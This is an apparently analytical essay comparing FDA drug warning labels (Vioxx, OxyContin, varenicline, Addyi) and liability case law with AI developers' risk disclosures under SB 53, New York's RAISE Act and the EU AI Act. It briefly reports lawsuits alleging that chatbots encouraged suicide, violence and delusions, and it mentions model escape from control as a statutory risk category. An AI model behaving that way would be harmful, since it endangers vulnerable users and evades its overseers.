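| Reassuring data | Similar rates on Vioxx and three other painkillers in other trials | 21 serious clotting events on Vioxx and 35 on placebo in two trials of elderly patients |
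| Advice | Patients who need low-dose aspirin should keep taking it | Similar advice on aspirin; caution in patients with a history of ischaemic heart disease; no long-term use of 50 mg |

In the negotiation, the FDA got Merck's preferred explanation removed. The label described the result as a higher risk on Vioxx, whereas Merck's press releases had described it as a lower risk on naproxen. Doctors could find the figures in the tables, but Merck kept the heading it had asked for.

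In 2004, Kweder told the senators that choosing between a precaution and a warning was very difficult and not particularly helpful, and that the agency was about to merge the two sections. But in July 2001, Merck's planners had forecast that sales in 2006 would be 50% lower than planned if the heart risk went under "Warnings", and 25% higher if the wording was milder than expected and did not mention clotting. The planners may have been wrong about how doctors would react, but their forecasts gave Merck a strong financial reason to care about a choice the regulator considered minor.

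### Did the 2002 label soften the risk?

The heart result was probably placed one rank too low on the label. VIGOR was a large randomised trial, and the difference it found was very unlikely to be due to chance. For the 50 mg dose, it already met today's federal standard for a warning, which is reasonable evidence of a causal link. The case for a warning was weaker at the lower doses that most patients took, because the two placebo-controlled trials had found no excess of heart problems at 25 mg.

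The word "unknown" is harder to judge. Nobody knew in 2002 whether Vioxx caused heart attacks at ordinary doses, and the label also disclosed that Merck had not done a trial designed to find out. But "unknown" can describe anything from a faint suspicion to a strong one. Two FDA reviewers had found the innocent explanation poorly supported, and doctors could not learn that from the label. Payne quotes Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who testified for the plaintiffs, as saying that a fivefold difference in heart attacks was important to the decision to take the drug, even though VIGOR was not definitive.

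In *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*, a memorandum to fellow Democrats based on more than 20,000 pages of Merck documents, Congressman Waxman (2005) reported that Merck told its sales representatives to emphasise the word "unknown" when doctors raised safety concerns. While the negotiation was still going on, Merck had forbidden them to mention the VIGOR trial. It had also given them a card to show doctors that omitted the trial and suggested that patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on similar drugs. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter for playing down the heart findings in its promotion (Josefson, 2001, *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib*). Waxman had no comparable documents from other companies and could not say whether Merck's conduct was unusual.

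The new label also added a sentence under "Warnings" saying that the risk of stomach damage was significantly lower with Vioxx than with naproxen, while the heart risk appeared under "Precautions". The stomach benefit was real, and its placement had some logic, since the sentence qualified an existing warning about stomach bleeding. At a press conference that April, Merck suggested that the placebo data tempered the heart precaution, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002). Those data also showed, as the label disclosed, that eight patients on Vioxx had died of clotting events, against three on a placebo.

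The new label's Precautions text covered three studies but left out ADVANTAGE, a 12-week trial of about 5,500 patients on 25 mg of Vioxx or naproxen. Kweder therefore went too far when she maintained, in her written statement to the Senate, that the label reflected "all that was known at the time" about the possible heart risk. Merck had finished ADVANTAGE in March 2000 but did not submit it for review until the FDA asked. Kweder told the senators that too few patients in it had heart trouble to extend the VIGOR result to lower doses. FDA scientists had earlier described a trend towards more heart attacks on Vioxx in the trial. Scolnick had complained in April 2001 that its numbers were too small and that the FDA would "data dredge" them. A label need not include a small and ambiguous trial, but ADVANTAGE bore directly on a question listed as unknown on the label.

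Delay is the clearest failing. Two years passed between Merck's report to the FDA and the new label, including 14 months after the advisory committee had recommended the change. Kweder testified in 2004 that such changes normally took several months at most. Part of the extra time went to collecting data the FDA had requested, but the agency could have put the VIGOR figures on the label in early 2001 and revised the text as more results came in. KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* reports that in 2005 Kweder called the delay a lapse and said the FDA could not tell a company how its label must look. The agency gained the power to order label changes two years later.

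### Withdrawal and Merck's defence

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial called APPROVe found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking 25 mg of the drug, the usual dose, than among those taking a placebo. The trial was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, and the difference emerged after 18 months. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the result.

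Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, defended the company at the 2004 Senate hearing. He testified that before the APPROVe trial's results, combined data from randomised trials with more than 28,000 patients had shown no difference in heart trouble between Vioxx and either a placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. He said Merck had published unfavourable results, kept studying the drug, and withdrawn it within days of learning of a proven risk. He added that his wife had taken Vioxx until the day it was withdrawn. Kweder testified that she believed Merck had acted responsibly throughout and cooperated with the FDA.

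This defence is strongest for Merck's decision not to withdraw Vioxx earlier. Reasonable people could have kept the drug on the market in 2002, especially for patients prone to stomach bleeding. The defence is weaker for the label, because a warning needs less evidence than a withdrawal does. Doctors could have used the VIGOR result to choose another painkiller for patients with weak hearts, even without proof that Vioxx caused the heart attacks.

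The harm caused by the delay is uncertain. Before the withdrawal, US pharmacies dispensed more than 100 million prescriptions, most of them after the VIGOR result. Waxman cited one study's estimate that 88,000 to 140,000 Americans may have suffered heart attacks, strokes and other serious complications related to the drug. Gilmartin dismissed such estimates as speculation. Even with an accurate total, we would still not know how many of these people would have avoided Vioxx if the label warning had been stronger or had come sooner.

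In April 2005 the FDA concluded that anti-inflammatory painkillers as a class, including naproxen, probably raised the risk of heart trouble, and it recommended a boxed warning for all of them. Gilhooley observed that the agency extended the finding to Celebrex without requiring a trial showing that Celebrex itself caused harm.

### OxyContin's claim about abuse

The FDA and Merck disagreed over how to describe a risk of Vioxx, but the agency seems to have shared Purdue Pharma's optimism about OxyContin, the company's slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995. The label's section on drug abuse and dependence included the claim that delayed absorption, as provided by the tablets, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug".

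The theory was that a drug which enters the blood slowly gives no sudden high, so it appeals less to people who misuse drugs. That is true only while the tablet is intact. The same label warned patients not to break, chew or crush the tablets, because that could release a dangerous dose at once.

Patrick Radden Keefe recounts in *Empire of Pain* (2021) that Purdue had not run clinical studies of OxyContin's potential for abuse. The company did have some evidence against the claim. Art Van Zee, a doctor in rural Virginia, wrote in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009) that Purdue's own testing in 1995 had shown that 68% of the oxycodone could be extracted from a crushed tablet. Given what the company knew when the label appeared, the sentence therefore counts as softening. The phrase "is believed" made the claim sound modest, but readers could not tell who believed it or on what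 evidence.

It remains unclear who wrote the sentence. Keefe describes conflicting accounts from a Purdue official and from Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who oversaw the review and later took a job at Purdue. Wright's move to Purdue is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show who proposed the wording. FDA officials gave congressional investigators at the General Accounting Office a more innocent account, published in *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003). They said the agency had thought at the time that a slow-release opioid would be less likely to be abused, and conceded that the wording was unfortunate.

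Purdue's use of the idea is better documented. In 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin. It admitted that some supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less subject to abuse than other painkillers, with the intent to defraud or mislead. The approved sentence did not permit all of those claims, but it gave sales representatives official text to start from. An unsupported reassurance can be more harmful than a missing warning because a company can cite the regulator's approval to anyone who doubts it.

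In July 2001, after widespread reports of abuse and overdose, Purdue and the FDA removed the sentence, which had been on the label for more than five years. They added a boxed warning that compared the drug's potential for abuse to that of morphine, and they specified more narrowly which patients should receive it.

### Findings that stayed in the FDA's files

Doctors may also miss a risk that the regulator has already examined and written up. In *Lost in Transmission*, a 2009 commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schwartz and Woloshin compared FDA reviews of new drugs with the labels that followed. They concluded that much of the critical information the agency has when it approves a drug may never reach the label or the relevant journal articles.

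One serious example is Zometa, a drug for cancer patients. The People's Pharmacy's *Lost in Transmission* recounts that in trials, an 8 mg dose worked no better than a 4 mg dose and did more harm. Among patients on the higher dose, 5.2% had kidney damage and 33% died, compared with 2.3% and 19% on the lower dose. According to the German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief, the official information mentioned the kidney problem without figures and left out the difference in deaths, even in a 2008 edition. A doctor considering a larger dose for a very sick patient would have needed to know about that difference.

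Labels can also omit how little a drug helps. People over 64 took 31 minutes to fall asleep on Rozerem, Takeda's insomnia drug, and 38 minutes on a placebo. Volunteers who took it did not report sleeping longer or better. International Business Times' *Key information missing from U.S. drug labels* reported that neither result was on the label. A patient who knew the benefit was about seven minutes might accept very little risk.

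Schwartz and Woloshin also found that labels almost always left out the reviewers' uncertainty about whether a drug did more good than harm. As Pink Sheet summarised their argument, doctors cannot tell the drugs that reviewers endorsed enthusiastically from those they viewed with great scepticism. Schwartz and Woloshin pointed out that companies write the labels, which is a plausible cause, but the FDA approves the text and had the missing figures in its own files. These examples do not establish that a company asked to leave a figure out, since a reviewer may not have thought to ask for it.

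Sepracor, another maker of sleeping pills whose label the researchers criticised, replied that healthcare providers could ask for more detailed information. But a doctor who has no reason to suspect that anything is missing is unlikely to ask. The commentary shows that a regulator can have the evidence, the expertise and the final say and still approve a label without an important figure. It cannot show how common such omissions are, because it relied on a handful of chosen drugs. The researchers wrote that "we need to disseminate what is already known" (quoted in Dartmouth Medical School, 2009) and proposed a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms, with numbers.

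### When a weaker warning is a correction

A regulator that treated every weaker warning as unjustified would never remove one, and labels would keep listing hazards that later research had ruled out. Varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix to help people stop smoking, is a useful test case because its most prominent warning was removed.

The FDA approved varenicline in 2006. Reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour among people taking it followed, and in 2009 the agency required a boxed warning. The reports were hard to interpret because giving up nicotine can cause low mood and agitation, and smokers already have higher rates of mental illness. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell how many of these people would have become ill anyway, so the FDA also required a large trial.

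Before that trial had finished, Pfizer sought to have the boxed warning removed, relying on smaller trials and observational studies. In October 2014 most members of an FDA advisory committee voted to keep the warning, and the FDA did so.

Robert Anthenelli and colleagues published the results of the trial, known as EAGLES, in the *Lancet* in 2016. They assigned about 8,000 smokers, roughly half of whom had a current or past psychiatric disorder, to varenicline, bupropion (another stop-smoking drug), nicotine patches or a placebo. Among smokers with no psychiatric history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had a moderate or severe psychiatric reaction, compared with 2.4% of those on a placebo. Among smokers with a psychiatric history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

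A second advisory committee met that September. Ten of its 19 members voted to remove the boxed warning, four to change it and five to keep it. The FDA removed it in December 2016.

This decision made the risk look smaller and gave Pfizer a commercial advantage it had sought for years. But it corrected the warning rather than softened it, because the evidence changed first and the new text matched that evidence. The trial compared the drug with a placebo for the hazard described in the boxed warning, in people with and without psychiatric histories. The FDA also kept the psychiatric risk in the label's ordinary warnings, which was sensible because the rate was slightly higher among people with a history of mental illness.

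The committee's divided vote shows that a correction can still be open to dispute. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which sold bupropion, had paid for the trial, and FDA reviewers had raised concerns about how some sites recorded psychiatric reactions. A member who gave those concerns more weight could reasonably have voted to keep the boxed warning. Removing it in 2014, while the decisive trial was still running, would have been much harder for the FDA to defend.

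## Changing a warning after release, and liability when it is missing

The trials that settled what the labels of Vioxx and varenicline should say finished years after the FDA had approved the drugs. This is common because companies' trials before approval are too small to find rare harms and too short to find slow ones. If a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 patients, a company that tests it on 3,000 people has roughly a 74% chance of seeing no cases. It would need to test about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a single case would not prove that the drug caused it. *Drug Preemption and the Need to Reform the FDA Consultation Process* (Gilhooley, 2008) quotes FDA commissioner George Larrick, who told Congress in 1964 that the early period of marketing is "a final step in the testing of the product".

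Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) measured how often this last step reveals something serious. They followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, looking for safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. By early 2017, 71 (32%) had at least one such event. Among those 71, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. An older study, summarised in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, estimated a 20% chance that a new drug would gain a boxed warning or leave the market within 25 years.

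The rate depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But most of those actions were new entries among the ordinary warnings, which Downing's team did not count, and only six of the drugs gained a boxed warning. The gap between 32% and 69% is therefore weak evidence on whether quick approvals let through more dangerous drugs. But *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies linking faster approvals to more safety events after release, and notes that these approvals often rest on fewer and shorter trials.

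AI developers have less time than drug companies to find such harms and warn of them, since they replace their models within months.

### Changes a company can make on its own

A drug company can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the new text. It sends the agency a "changes being effected" supplement and can use the revised label as soon as the agency receives it. The FDA first allowed this in 1965, according to *Brief for Respondents* (Frederick, Crimmins and Newman, 2018), a Supreme Court filing for patients suing Merck. The company must have newly acquired information, which can be a new analysis of old data, and the evidence must meet the usual standard for that section of the label. If the FDA later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug with the new text.

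A company can use this procedure only to strengthen a warning, and must get approval before weakening one. This makes sense because an unnecessary warning may put some patients off a useful drug for a few months, but the FDA can remove it, whereas nobody can undo an injury that a warning would have prevented. Boxed warnings are probably an exception. Gilhooley reads the rules as suggesting that only the FDA can require one, so a company would normally add its own warning to the ordinary ones.

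In 2003 the FDA's lawyers asserted in their draft policy on pre-emption that companies do not use this freedom because they fear enforcement if the agency disagrees. Jenkins answered with figures from the agency's database.

| Fiscal year | All labelling supplements | Marked "changes being effected" | Marked as needing prior approval | Not marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 701 | 289 | 81 | 331 |
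| 2002 | 655 | 267 | 96 | 292 |
| 2003, probably to May | 439 | 186 | 92 | 161 |

These counts refute the lawyers, but they are a weaker measure of how many warnings companies added, because some of the supplements made only minor editorial changes and FDA staff had left more than 40% of the total unmarked.

Jenkins also said that after a company used the procedure, the FDA rarely decided that the added statement was inappropriate. It usually negotiated new wording, and he knew of no case in which it had taken enforcement action. Doctors can therefore read a warning while the company and the FDA negotiate its text. The heart findings from the VIGOR trial, by contrast, stayed off Vioxx's label throughout the negotiation.

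### Changes the FDA can order

Before 2007, the FDA had only drastic remedies when a company did not want to add a warning. According to Gilhooley, it could withdraw the drug after a formal hearing, suspend sales at once if there was an "imminent hazard", or go to court to seize the drug or stop its sale as misbranded. Each remedy could take the drug away from patients who needed it, so it was a poor way to settle a dispute over a warning, and companies presumably knew that the FDA would hesitate to use it.

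Congress gave the FDA a more proportionate power in 2007, as the agency's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013) explains. The FDA can now order a change when it learns of new safety information that it decides belongs on the label. It generally reserves this power for serious risks. *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft revision of the 2013 guidance, sets out the timetable in calendar days.

| Step | Time allowed |
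|---|---|
| The FDA sends the company a letter with proposed text | Starts the clock |
| The company submits new text, or a rebuttal arguing that no change is needed | 30 days from the letter |
| The two sides discuss any disagreement | Up to 30 days from the reply, unless the FDA extends it |
| The FDA can order specific wording in a specific place | Within 15 days of the end of discussion |
| The company submits the ordered text | 15 days from the order |
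| Or the company appeals | 5 days from the order |

At most 90 days pass between the FDA's letter and the company's submission of the ordered text, unless there is an extension or an appeal. A company that ignores the letter loses its right to a discussion. The FDA can give itself more time, for example to consult an advisory committee, so the deadlines are stricter for the company than for the agency.

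A company that disobeys can be fined up to $250,000 per violation and no more than $1 million in a single proceeding, which is little for the maker of a profitable drug. The greater threat is that the company may not lawfully ship the drug while it is in violation, and the FDA can ask a court to seize the stock.

The FDA expects orders to be rare because most companies agree to a text during the discussion, though not necessarily the one first proposed. In an estimate of the paperwork involved, the agency predicted that about 42 companies a year would send a rebuttal. It publishes every order but treats a letter about a single drug as confidential. Researchers looking for warnings that companies persuaded the FDA to soften may therefore be able to read the final label but not the wording the agency first proposed.

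### The order on Addyi

The dispute over Addyi, the drug for low sexual desire in women, was one of the few that got as far as an order. After approval, Sprout did further studies of Addyi with alcohol, this time in women, and argued that the results justified removing the boxed warning. The FDA disagreed. Investigators had delayed or skipped standing blood pressure readings for some women who had taken Addyi with alcohol, because the women already had low blood pressure lying down or felt dizzy. The missing readings were therefore likely to have been among the lowest, and an analysis that ignored them would make the combination look safer than it was.

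In April 2019 the FDA ordered new text allowing women to drink if they left a gap before their bedtime dose or skipped the dose that night. Sprout appealed and won part of what it wanted in the final label that October.

Under the old system, the FDA would have had to either keep negotiating or threaten to take Addyi off the market. The order let it require the boxed warning while women could still get the drug. The appeal also gave Sprout a real chance to get the decision changed, although more senior FDA officials, not an independent body, decided the appeal.

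The appeal was slow, however. A company has five days to appeal, but the appeals section of the FDA's draft guidance sets no deadline for the agency's answer. The delay did little harm to safety in Addyi's case because the stricter old label stayed in force. If the FDA had been trying to add a missing warning, patients would have gone without it for those six months.

### When patients can sue

Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep a label current. An injured patient can bring a failure-to-warn claim under state law, arguing that the maker knew or should have known of a risk and did not adequately disclose it. The maker often replies that federal law pre-empts the claim. Congress wrote an explicit pre-emption clause for medical devices in 1976 but has never written one for prescription drugs. In drug cases, pre-emption therefore usually depends on whether the company could have changed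 its label without breaking federal law.

The leading case is *Wyeth v. Levine* (Stevens, 2009). A clinician treated Diana Levine, a patient in Vermont, for nausea by injecting Wyeth's drug Phenergan into her arm. The drug reached an artery, and she lost the arm to gangrene. A Vermont jury awarded her damages even though the FDA had approved the label's warnings. The label mentioned gangrene, but Levine complained that it did not tell clinicians to use a slower, safer drip.

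Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three because the company could have used the "changes being effected" procedure. The majority held that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times", with one exception for a company that has "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change.

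A reasonable objection to letting juries judge warnings in this way is that a jury meets the person whom the drug injured but not the patients who would have avoided a useful drug because of a more frightening label. The FDA is supposed to consider both groups, but it cannot keep every label up to date, and the company usually hears about new injuries first. If approval protected the company from lawsuits, the company would have much less reason to act on what it heard.

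Jenkins had struggled with the same problem in 2003. He found it hard to see how a company could be liable for a text the FDA controlled, yet he objected to taking away patients' right to sue on such weak evidence. He was most comfortable with a defence for companies whose proposed warning the FDA had specifically considered and rejected. Even that worried him, because companies might overwhelm the agency with data to get a rejection on record.

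#### Makers of generic drugs

Two years after Levine won, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for generics. Gladys Mensing and another patient had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, and developed a severe movement disorder. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) they argued that the manufacturers should have strengthened their warnings. But federal law requires a generic's label to match the brand-name drug's label, so a generic's maker cannot add a warning on its own. The court held, by five votes to four, that federal law pre-empted the claims.

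Justice Thomas, who wrote for the majority, conceded that from the patients' point of view the difference between the two cases "makes little sense". A patient's right to compensation can depend on whether the pharmacist hands over the brand-name or the generic version of a drug. This result follows from the labelling rules. About nine in ten US prescriptions are for generics, so most patients rely on a warning that the maker of their pills has no power to improve. When the FDA changes a brand-name label, it usually notifies the generic makers afterwards, and they have 30 days to submit the same change.

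#### What counts as a refusal

*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) concerned the "clear evidence" exception. More than 500 patients said that Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug, had caused unusual and severe thigh bone fractures. Merck had asked the FDA to let it add a warning, and the agency refused in 2009. Merck argued, with the federal government's support, that the refusal showed the FDA would not have accepted a warning about these injuries.

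The patients' lawyers read the refusal differently. Frederick and colleagues pointed out that Merck's proposal had described the injuries as "stress fractures", which are usually minor, incomplete breaks. The FDA objected that these might not be clearly related to the severe fractures in the medical literature, and it invited Merck to try again. In 2010 the agency announced that it would require a warning about the severe fractures. On this account, Merck was trying to excuse its failure to warn adequately by pointing to the FDA's rejection of a bad warning. The lawyers were arguing for one side, but the text of the FDA's letter gives them some support.

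The Supreme Court set a stricter test. A company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The test is close to the defence that Jenkins was willing to accept. Its full-disclosure requirement makes it harder for a company to benefit from a weak proposal.

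The court did not decide whether Merck had met the test. A trial judge ruled in 2022 that it had, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024 and revived the patients' claims. Fifteen years after the FDA sent its letter, judges still disagreed about what the agency had rejected. A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by stating, whenever it rejects a warning, whether it objects to the wording or doubts the risk itself.

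### Roundup and the label its maker could not change

In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (June 2026), the Supreme Court considered a product whose maker had less freedom than a drug company to change its warnings. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Court overturned the award by 7 votes to 2.

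The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticide labels, has repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is not likely to cause cancer. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies it as a probable carcinogen. Once the EPA has approved a label, the manufacturer must use it and cannot add a hazard warning without the agency's permission. Congress also barred states from imposing pesticide labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The majority reasoned that a jury verdict requiring a cancer warning fell under this ban.

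Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the real federal requirement was the general ban on misbranded pesticides, which covers labels that lack a necessary warning. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that, on this view, Missouri law added nothing to what federal law already required. Jackson also objected that the ruling left Durnell with no remedy.

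The majority's strongest argument is that it is unfair to punish a company for omitting words the law forbade it to use. Monsanto would have risked civil and criminal penalties if it had added the warning on its own. The drawback is that only the EPA can correct a mistake on the label. The Supreme Court thought existing safeguards dealt with this problem. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the EPA can demand more data, and anyone can petition the agency to change a label and then challenge its answer in court. Those safeguards are useful, but they do nothing for people who are already ill, and they all depend on the agency's willingness to reconsider. Its routine reviews can be 15 years apart.

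Hjelmaas expects the ruling to end most of the thousands of pending Roundup claims and to encourage companies under similar statutes to raise the same defence. The ruling should not protect makers of brand-name drugs to the same extent, because the drug statute has no such clause and those companies can strengthen their own warnings. A law that gave an agency the final say over AI warnings and also stopped developers from adding warnings could, perhaps unintentionally, take away users' right to sue.

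### The states' claims against OpenAI

No US agency approves the warnings in ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot argue, as Monsanto did, that a regulator required the text it used. At least ten states have sued the company over ChatGPT's safety. Their claims mostly allege deception, meaning false or misleading statements, rather than failure to warn, meaning not disclosing a risk. A company that calls a product safe and leaves out a danger it knows about can face both kinds of claim.

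Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI and its chief executive concealed serious risks when they released ChatGPT and falsely assured users that it was safe. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said at a news conference that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings. If the state can produce those warnings, they would matter as much as Merck's emails did in the Vioxx cases, because they would show what the company knew and when.

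Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The complaints allege that ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also challenge statements that most people would not think of as warnings, such as the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. A parent may treat an age rating as a judgement about safety, so a rating that is too low could mislead more people than a vague warning at the bottom of the screen.

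Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

These are all allegations. The number of states should not add much weight to them, because the eight October suits share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. The suits are closer to one investigation adopted by eight states than to eight separate ones. Private plaintiffs have brought more than a dozen further cases, many of which California courts have combined into a single proceeding.

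OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to what it called "industry-leading age-specific protections", and said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Better protections would be a good answer to a claim that ChatGPT is dangerous now, but a weaker one to a claim about what OpenAI told parents before it introduced them.

OpenAI's published tests could help either side. Its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, for example, gave the August 2025 model a far lower score on conversations about mental health than the October version. A state could cite the low score as evidence that the earlier model was unsafe and that OpenAI had the means to find out. OpenAI could reply that it didn't conceal the result, since it published the score itself. A court would then have to decide whether a figure in a technical document is an adequate warning to a parent who has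 never heard of system cards. This question is easier for drug companies, because in most states they can meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor.

Deception claims can also discourage disclosure, because a company can reduce its exposure to them by saying less about safety, whether or not its statements are true. Developers who faced only these claims might publish shorter and vaguer system cards. Failure-to-warn claims give companies a reason to disclose, because they can be liable for staying silent about a known risk.

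### Whether a chatbot is a product

Failure-to-warn claims often rely on product liability law, which developed around physical goods such as drugs, cars and ladders. Courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book generally cannot sue the publisher for selling a defective product. AI companies can argue that a chatbot's answers are more like the contents of a book than a physical product.

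Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged, among other things, that the company had failed to warn of the app's dangers. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas or expression in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

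The ruling was an important but limited early success for people suing AI companies. Conway was deciding whether the case could go forward, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and did not decide whether the app had caused the death. Other judges do not have to follow her ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the warnings were adequate.

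Her distinction may be hard to apply. A missing age check or on-screen warning is fairly clearly a feature of the app, but a reply that encourages a distressed teenager is both a product's output and a set of words. A failure-to-warn claim has an advantage here because it concerns what the company should have told users about the app, regardless of what the chatbot later said. The states have less need to settle the question because their consumer protection claims concern OpenAI's own statements, and a company can mislead people about either a service or a product.

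## What the law makes AI developers disclose, and who checks the text

Lawsuits over a missing warning usually begin after someone has been hurt, but California, New York and the European Union also have laws that make the largest AI developers describe certain risks in advance. In all three places the developer drafts the text, and no official has to approve it before the model is released.

### California's SB 53

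California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) archives the full text. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks across all their frontier models. They must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day they release it. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough.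 Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about the model, and the law's penalties do not apply to them.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in thousands of separate conversations would not meet this definition, however many people it hurt. SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to publish the self-harm results in its Fable 5.1 card.

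California punishes developers for false statements rather than approving statements in advance, as the FDA does. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer must also follow its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 does not give the attorney general power to stop a company from offering a model, a power the FDA has over drugs.

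Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but readers cannot check the justification themselves.

SB 53's rules on updating are weaker than those for drug labels. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A drug label must change as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a significant hazard, and SB 53 has no equivalent rule for when researchers find a new danger in an unchanged model. A developer that left a statement online after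 learning it was false might breach the ban on misleading statements, but omitting the new danger altogether would carry less legal risk.

Some information goes only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not cover these documents. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

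SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. If a company softened a warning, an employee who had seen an earlier draft of the system card could alert the state long before the draft emerged in a lawsuit.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework. A transparency report is also due by the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls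 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The two laws differ mainly in enforcement. A dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's act, and the state attorney general can also enforce parts of it. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version omits the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. An audit would have given someone outside the company a reason to compare the published text with the underlying tests. The new office may develop enough expertise to make that comparison itself, since the law charges large developers fees to fund oversight.

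The New York law does not cover companies that only build products on somebody else's model. For example, it does not require the deployer of a companionship app to pass on anything the developer disclosed. Separate chatbot laws regulate some of the notices that users see.

### What Europe's AI Office sees and what the public sees

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission about them, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as major cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Most of these providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply.

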